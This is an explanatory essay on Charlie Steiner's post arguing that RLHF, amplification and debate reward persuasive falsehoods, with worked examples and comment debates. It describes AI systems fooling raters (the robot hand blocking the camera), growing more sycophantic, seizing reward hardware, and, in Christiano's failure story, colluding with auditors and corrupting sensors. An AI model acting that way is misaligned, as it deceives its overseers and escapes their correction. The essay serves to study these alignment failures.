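# Charlie Steiner's "Take 9": do RLHF, amplification and debate solve outer alignment?

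## The post, the view it answers and the three methods

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence to do what people want. Part of the problem is choosing a training objective. Machine learning produces systems that score well on whatever measure their designers choose, but for most useful tasks nobody knows how to write down a measure on which a high score is worth having. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to base the measure on human judgement. Three such methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), iterated amplification (IDA, where the D stands for distillation) and debate. On 12 December 2022, Charlie Steiner published a two-minute post titled "Take 9: No, RLHF/IDA/debate doesn't solve outer alignment" on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety discussion takes place. He argues that all three methods reward an AI for what its human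 supervisor finds convincing, which is sometimes false.

Steiner has a PhD in condensed matter physics and works independently on value learning, the question of how a machine could learn what people value. The post is part of his *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (2022), a writing exercise in which he planned to write one short opinion a day for 25 days, or until he ran out, and reached fourteen. Take 9 opened what he called a week of RLHF takes, and three of the next four have RLHF in their titles. The post grew out of an earlier exchange of comments and keeps that tone. Steiner assumes that his readers already know the methods and have at least heard of outer alignment.

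### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two problems in getting a trained system to do what its designers want. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the goal the designers intended. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the objective the trained system actually pursues. Strictly, the inner problem arises only when the trained system is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some standard represented inside it.

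Their toy example is an agent in a maze that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to red things, and its behaviour looks the same either way until it meets a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If it then heads for the red objects, inner alignment has failed. Suppose instead that the designers had wanted the agent to leave the maze, but had rewarded it for reaching any door, including cupboard doors. Outer alignment would then have failed, because even an agent that pursued the reward perfectly would do the wrong thing.

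So the claim that RLHF solves outer alignment means that a system scoring as well as possible on RLHF's objective would do what people want. Whether training produces such a system is a separate question.

Steiner holds the distinction between inner and outer alignment loosely. In Take 8, three days earlier, he called it outstandingly useful for certain kinds of AI development but said it has "a limited domain of validity". Designers can sometimes get a good system from an imperfect objective, imperfectly learned, by reasoning directly about the finished product, and he thinks most present-day AI comes out useful and safe this way. He added that people who try to solve one side completely tend to find they have had to solve the other too. To get outer alignment entirely right, a training process would have to account for how the AI behaves beyond its training data, which is an inner alignment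 topic. An AI with perfect inner alignment would have to care about what its trainers were trying to convey, not just the raw scores. A commenter called this the most hand-wavy part of the post, which is fair, since Steiner spends about three sentences on it. Take 9 still relies on the distinction he had just urged readers to treat less strictly.

### RLHF

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the score. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

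Those answers trained a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. Add up the numbers over a clip and you have the clip's total reward, R. The model turns two totals into a prediction about the person's choice:

P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If A's total is one point higher than B's, the formula gives A about a 73% chance of winning the comparison; with a three-point lead the chance is about 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices. At the same time, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect as much predicted reward as it can. People compare new clips as the agent's behaviour changes, which helps to stop the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

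People make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is plainly better, so the researchers adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Random answers favour neither clip, and they average out over enough comparisons. The model has no term for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction.

Specifying a task this way took little human effort. The raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the goal, and the experiments with human feedback took between half an hour and five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. For a chatbot, raters judge written answers instead of clips, and the rest of the procedure is the same. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Compendium of problems with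 RLHF*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the need for this penalty as a defect of the method because the choice of its size seems arbitrary.

### Iterated amplification and HCH

RLHF needs a person who can recognize good work when they see it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sought a way to train systems on tasks where nobody can do this, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. Developers usually fall back on a measurable proxy such as user satisfaction, but the paper warned that a system that optimized this proxy strongly enough might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

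Their alternative starts with a person and an untrained model. In the amplification step, the person takes a question, such as which of two transit plans is better, and splits it into smaller ones: which plan is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines the results into a final answer. In the distillation step, the model trains on the question and the final answer until it can produce such answers on its own in one step. The person then repeats the process with the improved model, and together they can handle slightly harder questions. At first the model's help is worthless and it only learns to do what the person can do alone, but as it improves, the person's role shrinks to little more than coordination.

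Christiano and colleagues write that the objective in this loop is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". Nobody grades an answer against an outside standard. The person makes a value judgement when deciding how far a plan's lower cost makes up for its slowness, and the hope is that the model learns such judgements along with the skill.

The researchers tested the scheme on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. These results show that the loop can run stably without an external objective, but, as the researchers acknowledged, they cannot show whether people can break up messy real questions.

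The ideal behind the loop is called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had such a machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The process makes progress when each Hugh answers what he can and passes on only smaller parts of the question, much as a mathematician might delegate lemmas, but if every Hugh passes his question along unchanged, no one ever answers it.

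Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. A reader asked what a tower could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each to think. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, but admitted that most people were less hopeful. The reader also asked whether the tower might settle on an answer that brainwashes each Hugh into repeating it. Christiano replied that the definition allows many solutions if the questions do not shrink to a stopping point, and that someone would have to rule out a bad one.

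### Debate

In debate, the supervisor is a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AIs receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and at the end a person decides which of them said the most useful true thing. After training, users can skip the debate and take the answer that a debater would open with.

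Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. After each move the judge may feel sure and be wrong, so the exchange continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing every consideration about Alaska and Bali. If both are strong debaters, a claim's survival against the best attack on it is evidence about all the lines they didn't follow.

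Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is right, a debater does best by being honest, since a capable opponent will expose any dishonesty.

They support it with a result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. If the judge is a fast, reliable algorithm, it can settle the problems in a class called NP, those with solutions that are quick to verify, by checking a single debater's answer. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger. Counting primes is an example. Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many of them fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way.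 For a number of a hundred binary digits, about a hundred rounds narrow the range to a single number, and the judge, who until then has only added and subtracted, checks whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and say that whether human judges are good enough is an empirical question. In their own experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one, a protection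 that a judge of spoken or written argument doesn't have.

### The case for saying that this solves outer alignment

Steiner writes that he sees people claim this "surprisingly often", and he pictures them as newcomers. Some have just learned that outer alignment means telling an AI what we want, and have noticed that researchers have methods for doing that. Others have thought a little further and see uncertainty about human values as like any other uncertainty about the world. They think people are fairly good at finding things out, particularly when they only need to check the work of AI tools.

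The view is stronger than that portrait suggests. For years the standard worry was that no one could write a reward function that captured what people care about, and RLHF removes the need to write one. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, though critical of the method, cites the well-known backflip comparison, in which researchers spent two hours coding a reward by hand and got a clumsier flip than the one trained from roughly 900 human choices. Amplification and debate are attempts to help people judge work whose quality they can no longer recognise unaided. The view also had supporters in the field, including the *Compendium*'s author, who admits at the start of the post to having been one of the "junior alignment researchers" who took RLHF for a fairly good solution to outer alignment.

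In a LessWrong thread on this question, one participant said RLHF solves 80% of outer alignment, but did not calculate the figure and excluded problems where people themselves don't know the right answer. Another argued more carefully that any reward function breaks down if an AI optimises it hard enough, but that rewards from human feedback hold out longer than earlier ones did, and that better feedback and debate should make them hold out longer still. It is unclear whether they would withstand anywhere near as much optimisation as AI systems would apply if they took over most alignment research.

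The sharpest opponent in the thread would not call RLHF an advance at all. It is a reward button, on this account, as old as animal training, and it amounts to "leaving almost the whole process of what reward the AI actually gets undefined". Someone has to decide when to press the button, and in practice that someone was a hired rater who thought for a few seconds. (The same critic did count debate as real progress, though on a small part of the problem.)

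A participant who knew the work on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of web searches, disputed the description of the raters. Most had degrees, and they worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial, and spent ten minutes on the average comparison. The critic withdrew the "few seconds" claim and agreed that the difference mattered, but kept the conclusion. But the defender had already granted the main point, that RLHF's outer alignment properties depend "entirely" on what people can be brought to reward. If so, the method is no better than the judgements that go into it, and 80% or any other figure is an estimate of how good those judgements are.

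## The argument, step by step

Steiner makes his case in two short paragraphs and a one-line moral. The steps are:

1. RLHF, IDA and debate all reward an AI for claims that its supervisor finds convincing and palatable, whether or not they are true.
2. People make systematic errors, which run in the same direction each time, and they find some lies more compelling than the truth.
3. On some questions, therefore, the training objective pays more for a lie than for the truth.
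4. A scheme that works only if people become rational is not a solution to alignment.

If people err in this way and the methods reward what convinces them, an AI that pursued its objective perfectly would sometimes deceive its supervisors. That is a failure of outer alignment even without any intent to deceive. The point about rationality answers the objection that better raters would fully solve the problem.

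One class of questions on which lies win is enough to refute the claim that these methods solve outer alignment. How worrying this is depends on the size of that class, which Steiner doesn't estimate. As evidence of human error, he cites the previous five years of politics, and he warns readers not to assume that only other people fall for palatable lies. The warning is sensible, but politics is weak evidence about paid raters, because they have more reason than voters to check a claim.

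### RLHF and the robot hand

The claim about reward fits RLHF almost exactly, since the reward model predicts what raters will approve of and the AI learns to produce it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a case where raters approved of a failure. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, and said this fixed the problem. It also acknowledged that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

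Steiner mentioned the claw in the comment that grew into Take 9 but left it out of the post. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes it, next to his sentence about convincing and palatable claims. A participant in a LessWrong thread on RLHF called the example very weak and wondered how raters could have missed something so obvious in the published clip. One likely reason is that the clip, as OpenAI describes it, already contains the white lines, which give viewers a depth cue that the original raters lacked.

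The robot tried various movements, and those that looked like grasping earned reward, so we don't need to assume it meant to fool anyone. The fix worked because the researchers could see that the robot had not picked anything up. If they had been rating answers to a question they couldn't settle, they would have had no reason to look for a fix.

### What people pass on in IDA

In IDA, the model learns to imitate answers that a person puts together with AI help, rather than learning from a person's approval. The claim that IDA rewards convincing answers therefore needs a separate defence. Steiner argues in one sentence that what people are willing to pass on shapes the information that moves through the tree, and that training may amplify the resulting patterns.

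Steiner had worked this out at more length in an earlier post, "HCH Speculation Post #2A", which asks whether HCH, the ideal that IDA approximates, would give good answers if somebody could build it. The post opens with a scene from the fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry tries to factorise 181,429 with a time machine. He plans to read a note from his future self, change the numbers if they are wrong, and send the result back, so that only the right factors should pass through the loop unchanged. But the note he receives is a warning not to mess with time. Shaken, he copies it out and sends it back, so the message is stable even though it doesn't answer his question.

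In Steiner's version of HCH, each simulated person has about two weeks of subjective time to answer a question. He calls a set of messages an attractor if a person who receives one of them reliably sends out another from the same set. Very sad text might be an attractor, if reading it makes people write more of it. Lasting attractors must also be self-repairing, so that a reader who gets a slightly garbled version restores the pattern. A sequence of flashing lights that brainwashed people into passing it on would therefore be a terrible attractor. Steiner expects strong attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature, such as a way of framing the problem, an apparent solution that seems too important not to share, a joke, or a seductive conspiracy theory.

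Most of these are harmless in themselves. He worries that messages which survive many retellings do so because of human psychological weaknesses, and that this lowers the quality of the final answer. Training could make this worse, because a model that learns by predicting people, while copies of it feed into each other's answers, has an incentive to produce outputs that make those people easier to predict.

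A commenter replied that if a tree of imitated humans is doomed to end up in a bad attractor, so is ordinary human research. Steiner largely agreed but pointed to three differences. Every copy in the tree has the same person's blind spots, the messages between copies carry far less information than a person's memory does from one day to the next, and each copy has to return an answer, whereas a researcher can continue an unfinished thought the next day. The commenter thought that putting several people in the tree would help with the blind spots, and that the copies could decide what counts as an answer. Another reader thought the human failings that spoil any giant bureaucracy were a bigger danger than runaway messages. Steiner's original comment had made a similar point about people in bureaucracies acting against the interests of the whole.

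So for IDA the claim holds only in a weaker form. The tree favours messages that people will repeat, and many of those may be true. Steiner headed this part of his post "Pure speculation" and included no experiment.

### Debate

Steiner also gives debate one sentence, saying it "is just trying to hack the humans right from the start." This is close to right about the reward, because each debater trains to maximise its chance of winning over the judge. But the designers of debate knew that, and they rely on the opponent to make honesty the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues add that neither side has to lie, since each debater chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. The judge can also be instructed to punish any misleading move that the other side exposes. Steiner doesn't respond to any of these points.

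He could have taken a response from the same paper. Irving and colleagues consider a debate where Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. A judge may also keep believing an emotionally powerful point after the debater who made it has been caught misleading them about a different one. Irving and colleagues think good debaters would learn to influence the judge's belief bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise.

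*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats a game of Go as a debate in which each move is an argument for the player's strategy. The rules of Go determine the winner, so persuasion can't change the result. But the paper warns that in other debates, a misleading argument may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

The point about rationality doesn't rule out debate either. Irving and colleagues argue that there is a threshold of judging ability above which the debaters' capacity becomes the main limit. They don't know whether people are above it. If people fall short, they suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, training them, or identifying and avoiding questions people can't judge. All of this requires judges who are good enough, which is a weaker requirement than being rational.

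### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how RLHF turns a bias in the ratings into a much larger bias in the model. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a model can give one of two answers to a question, a true one and a pleasing false one, and raters prefer the falsehood 80% of the time. To predict that win rate with its usual formula, known as Bradley-Terry, the reward model has to score the falsehood higher by

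ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The penalty for drifting from the original model usually measures drift by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and a number called β sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible model under this arrangement. It gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For two answers, this means

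new odds of the falsehood = old odds × exp(1.39 / β)

With β = 0.5 the multiplier is 16. If the original model's odds of giving the true answer rather than the false one were 3 to 1, the trained model's odds are 3 to 16. The probability of a true answer falls from 75% to about 16%.

The table shows how often the trained model tells the truth under other assumptions, always starting from 75%.

| How often raters prefer the falsehood | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
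|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 55% | 71% | 67% | 29% |
| 80% | 43% | 16% | about 1 time in 350,000 |

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising text. Their method skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum. Real training doesn't reach that optimum exactly, so the bottom right-hand figure isn't a literal prediction. The middle row is more worrying, because a rater bias of 55 to 45 would be easy to overlook. The top row is good news for RLHF, because where raters lean towards the truth, the same process makes the model more truthful than it was.

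Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it only measures the 80% more precisely. The standard error would be four percentage points with a hundred comparisons and 0.4 with ten thousand. The reward model has learned the raters' preference correctly. One reason Rafailov and colleagues give for training on preferences is that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. But if the raters hold the misconception too, training on their preferences makes the model repeat it more often.

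Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Like the example, their proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers, with the extremes counting for more as optimisation gets stronger. A bias towards agreement in most comparisons isn't always enough, because a few pairs in which raters strongly reject agreement can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. Training also changes a model less if it already strongly favours the true answer. In the example with β = 0.5, a model that started with odds of 999 to 1 for the true answer would still give it about 98% of the time.

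They also measured how often publicly available reward models prefer sycophantic responses. For each question in a set where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise, that a reward model can learn annotators' bias and training can then amplify it.

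These results support Steiner's claim about RLHF and give a rough estimate of the problem's size for one kind of falsehood. But the correction got the higher reward on most of the questions, which a reader would not expect from the phrase "RLHF rewards deception".

### Epicycles and stone soup

Steiner then turns to people who accept the problem but keep the objective. He accuses them of adding epicycles, the extra circles astronomers used to keep the Earth at the centre of their models of the heavens. A researcher who notices that an objective rewards deception may decide that deception is a separate problem and study how to prevent it. Or, in Steiner's more charitable version, they may come to see inner alignment as the part that really needs solving.

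He thinks preventing deception is reasonable to study, but denies that studying it justifies keeping an objective that rewards deception. He ends the post with the line "Even when you make stone soup, you don't eat the stone." In the folk tale, travellers boil a stone in a pot of water and persuade villagers to add vegetables and meat until it becomes a real soup, so the stone gets everyone started but contributes nothing to the meal.

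Shapira and colleagues propose a fix of roughly the kind he has in mind. They keep the learned reward and subtract a penalty whenever the model agrees with a user's false belief, setting it just high enough that training doesn't make the model more sycophantic. They prove that this changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible. But the penalty requires detecting agreement, and they warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that a model trained against it may learn to exploit its mistakes. The original reward would still favour any flattery the detector missed.

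So Steiner is right that adding a fix doesn't make the original objective a good one, but the comparison to the stone is harsh. Human ratings carry a lot of information about what people want, and the correction by Shapira and colleagues is meant to keep that information while removing one bias. If the combination worked well enough, it would be fair to call RLHF part of a solution, though not the whole of it.

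### Whether there is a target to miss

Steiner doesn't say outright that these methods never specify what the AI should aim at, though some readers may take the post to make this deeper complaint. The critic who called RLHF's reward undefined had said something close to this. Steiner assumes, in his argument about convincing lies, that there is a truth for the AI to tell.

Two passages hint at the deeper complaint. When Steiner describes the optimists who treat uncertainty about human values like any other uncertainty, he adds "so their thinking goes", which sounds like disagreement, but he never says what is wrong with the comparison. His moral about schemes that need people to converge on rational behaviour also suggests that he doesn't expect human judgements to settle on one answer on their own.

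The missing objection is in Take 7, which Steiner (2022) posted four days earlier. He urges researchers to stop talking about "the human's utility function", a single scale that ranks every outcome by how much a person wants it. He argues that people are made of atoms, and atoms don't come with preferences attached. Observers attribute preferences to people because it is a convenient way to model them, and since a person can be modeled in more than one way, there is more than one set of preferences to attribute. An AI that looked for the correct set would be looking for something that doesn't exist. Steiner thinks an aligned AI has to do something more like learning a trustworthy process.

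A commenter objected that there is always a fact about what a person would do in a given situation, so some function must describe it, however messy. Steiner answered that even if arbitrarily messy functions are allowed, there is no unique one. He added that physics also predicts human behaviour, but nobody wants an AI to conclude that people really want to follow the laws of physics. Another commenter thought reflection could help, by letting people decide how to develop their preferences from the rough versions they have now.

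If Take 7 is right, uncertainty about human values is unlike uncertainty about the mass of a planet, and even a rater who never fell for a lie could not resolve it. This would strengthen the case against RLHF, but Take 9 doesn't depend on it. Someone can believe in a correct utility function and still accept that raters prefer some falsehoods. Even if there are many acceptable ways to describe what people want, "whatever persuades them" need not be one of them.

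### What Steiner preferred

Take 9 offers no replacement, but Steiner returned to the question in Take 10, "Fine-tuning with RLHF is aesthetically unsatisfying", and Take 13, "RLHF bad, conditioning good". Before RLHF, a language model predicts how a text will continue, and Steiner values its well-calibrated probabilities. RLHF turns it into something more like an agent that steers text towards high scores. One such model learned to steer its text towards a wedding party, whatever the subject. Steiner says developers dealt with this by stopping the training early and patching problems as they appeared, and he has little confidence in either approach.

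Steiner preferred to keep the model as a predictor and condition it on human ratings. Developers collect ratings of many texts, put each rating before its text, and train the model to predict the whole sequence. A user then supplies a high rating and the start of an answer, and the model continues as a highly rated text would. The user can ask for a high score that people regularly achieve. He expected such answers to exploit raters less than the highest-scoring possible answer would.

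In the worked example, suppose each answer is marked approved or not approved, and the falsehood earns approval four times as often as the truth. Asking for an approved answer multiplies the odds of the falsehood by 4, where RLHF with β = 0.5 multiplied them by 16. The model would then tell the truth 43% of the time, which is better than the 16% under RLHF but worse than the 75% it started with. Steiner acknowledges that conditioning still exploits raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score rises. He also thought it made the model's task harder and was unsure how useful it would be for AI systems that act in the real world.

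In the most detailed objection under Take 13, a commenter disputed Steiner's remark that RLHF tries to get the highest score available. The commenter said that the models produced by training don't do this, and that it is doubtful that the learning algorithm does unless someone proves that it converges. The commenter added that the whole process doesn't do it either, because researchers check whether a model is just producing bad samples that trick the reward model. Steiner admitted that his wording had been sloppy.

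This matters for predictions about real systems, which can turn out better than their objective if someone notices the problem and intervenes. It doesn't show that RLHF solves outer alignment, since the checking is extra work that people do because they don't trust the objective. The checking also works only when the researchers can tell a good answer from one that merely scores well, as they could with the robot hand.

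## The replies in the comments

### How an AI trained with RLHF could kill everyone

The longest exchange under Take 9 began when a commenter asked how an AI trained with RLHF would end up killing everyone if researchers had solved both inner alignment and wire-heading. Wire-heading is when an AI gains reward by controlling the process that delivers it instead of doing the task. The commenter thought any halfway reasonable supervisor would penalise killing everyone.

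Steiner answered that halfway reasonable supervision would "only discourage getting caught". In toy experiments, the worst an agent can do is fool its evaluators because it can't take over the supervision, but an agent trained in the real world might be able to. Its reward model could learn, correctly, that actions which physically interfere with the reward process get special ratings. The AI would then have a motive to seize the reward hardware, even after deployment, when the hardware no longer did anything. Steiner agreed that the AI probably wouldn't kill everyone if the reward model never learned this, perhaps because developers had patched the scheme. It would go back to plans like those that had fooled its evaluators in training, though sufficiently powerful plans might kill people by accident.

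The commenter pointed out that Steiner had just described wire-heading, which the question had set aside. Any reward is vulnerable to wire-heading, even a perfect one given only for true claims, so it is no reason to single out RLHF. The commenter asked why Steiner didn't write a post against reinforcement learning in general. This is a good objection, and Steiner didn't contest it. He replied that he had never required an outer alignment failure to be fatal. He called himself ambitious because he wanted an AI with an incentive to do the best things, and he thought that merely failing to do what people want was enough of a failure to write a post about.

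The commenter set a lower standard for solving outer alignment. They argued that if a failure leaves people alive and in power, people will fix it the way they fix everything else, through "iteration, innovation, and regulation". On this view, a reward signal that leaves people alive and in power solves the important part of outer alignment, and RLHF seems to provide one, aside from the problem of wire-heading.

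Neither Steiner nor the commenter thought RLHF would probably kill everyone if wire-heading were ruled out, and the commenter didn't deny that it rewards some deception. Much of their remaining disagreement was over the word "solve". Steiner's use fits the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, since a gap between objective and goal that people can live with is still a gap. The commenter's use is closer to what someone would want to know before building the system. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets a standard between survival and the best outcome, since one of its conditions requires that people can get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligent AI.

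But the lower standard depends on the prediction that people will notice failures in time to fix them. To support this prediction, the commenter cited the early parts of "Another (outer) alignment failure story", a piece of informal fiction by Paul Christiano. There, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from the city look good. People fix all of these without much trouble by adding more sensors and large penalties for fraud discovered later.

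But the world in the story keeps getting more complicated. Machines come to build and run the sensors and design the safety regulations. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but eventually can't tell real warnings from bogus ones. In the end the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors without leaving a trace in any report, and people are either dead or powerless.

The commenter put this ending down to wire-heading and so didn't count it against RLHF's reward. But the ending is hard to separate from the rest of the story, because the machines aim throughout for a record with no trouble in it, and colluding with an auditor serves that aim just as seizing the sensors does. The early fixes worked because people found out afterwards that they had been fooled. Steiner's argument is about errors that supervisors don't recognise as errors, which iteration can't correct. Christiano did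 present the story as pessimistic, mainly because he expected people to have more time to solve such problems and to make more progress. He also thought one of its least realistic parts was that every machine's aims were a natural extension of its training objective. So the story is a reason to doubt that iteration will always work, but not much of a reason to expect the catastrophe.

### Argument networks

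Another commenter proposed a method meant to deal with human error directly. *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* represents an argument as a network in which each node is one small step, so anyone who accepts every node has accepted the whole argument. An AI system predicts how various human reviewers would judge each step, and a score function uses those predictions to estimate the argument's reliability. AI systems compete to write the score functions. The post compares these systems to magicians who set rules for other magicians, such as a ban on cards. A superintelligence would know which people are hard to fool with which kinds of argument, and could build that knowledge into the score function.

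People can check the rules for consistency. If AI systems can build high-scoring arguments both for and against a claim, the score function doesn't separate good arguments from bad, and people should reject it.

Steiner's first impression was that the score function was "doing a whole lot of work" and might be one of the epicycles he had complained about. The commenter suggested this might mean that anyone who could write a function to sort good arguments from bad would have more or less solved alignment already, so the proposal may only hide the problem. The commenter disagreed with that objection and offered to explain why to anyone who asked.

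After reading further, Steiner objected to the consistency requirement. He said it treats arguments as the end of thinking when they are also steps along the way, and that an AI should be able to argue both for and against a conclusion. He didn't think people's ability to evaluate arguments could serve as ground truth, even under carefully arranged conditions, and preferred to use arguments as drafts.

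The commenter replied, "Rhetorically I might ask, what would the alternatives be?" and then distinguished two ways of being convinced. An argument can persuade a person somewhat, or it can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, as a mathematical proof does. The proposal relies on the second kind as much as possible. Computer programs written by the AI would do much of the work, and arguments would be needed only to establish what people may conclude from a program's output. The network could still include tentative assumptions if they were labelled as tentative.

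Consistency is a useful test, but it misses the errors that Steiner was worried about. Suppose reviewers accept the best argument for some falsehood 80% of the time and the best argument against it 20% of the time. A score function that passes whatever most reviewers accept will pass the falsehood and reject the truth, and no contradiction will appear. The test detects reviewers who will believe anything, but not reviewers with a steady bias. It works better when people can check a claim's consequences. A false claim about a piece of software implies that the software will do something it doesn't do, and a large enough network should come across that discrepancy. Claims about what is good for people have fewer checkable consequences.

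The question about alternatives was still fair. Treating arguments as drafts leaves open who decides when a draft is good enough, and if a person decides, the training signal again depends on that person's judgement.

### The layman and the Poincaré conjecture

A third commenter imagined two experts trying to convince a layman with an IQ of 90 about the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether anyone had run experiments like that. The commenter didn't see how someone who had tried and failed for years to understand calculus could tell good arguments from bad ones in a field so far beyond them.

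The answer was a link to *Debate update*, a 2020 post in which Barnes and Christiano report on debates they ran with human debaters and human judges, many of them about physics problems. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat and changed the rules to prevent this. For instance, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the time of the statement, so that the opponent could later question that copy, which wouldn't know which part of the argument had been attacked.

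They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The honest debater says the number isn't prime and cites a test that can establish this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she picks a number X in that range and makes two claims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none between X and the square root.

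One of those claims must be false, and the honest debater knows this but can't say which. If he always could, he could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times, and factoring is so hard that a widely used form of encryption depends on it. The dishonest debater can likewise say that his argument contains a mistake but she doesn't know where. The prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues used to explain their method avoids this problem because they assumed debaters who play perfectly and always know which half is wrong.

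Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to succeed, since an honest debater could probably explain to the judge that his proof is far easier to check than his opponent's claims. In the physics debates they found no such way to tell the two sides apart. Honest arguments were long too, and two of them already had around 30 steps with less than half written out. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step. If sixty independent steps all have to hold and the judge is 99% sure of each, the whole argument still has only a 55% chance of being right.

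This problem differs from Steiner's because it can arise even with a judge who has no biases and never misjudges a step. The link therefore gave the commenter another reason for doubt but didn't quite answer the question, which was about the judge's own limits. Barnes and Christiano come closest to answering it when they remark that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The experts' confidence may rest on experience and on concepts that the layperson doesn't have.

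### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to get round the problem by giving the second debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one where she thinks he is wrong, says whether his figure is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. After the last split, a person judges what is left. In this zero-sum game, Alice scores more the further off Bob was, provided she named the right direction, and the stakes rise as the debate approaches the human judgement.

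Suppose Alice defends a falsehood with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to choose one subclaim to attack and would pick the false one one time in ten. Now he can say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true but that they aren't all true. Alice can't reliably point to a probability that is wrong, so she gains very little by lying.

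The main theorem has two halves. If the argument meets two conditions, an honest Alice can secure a payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

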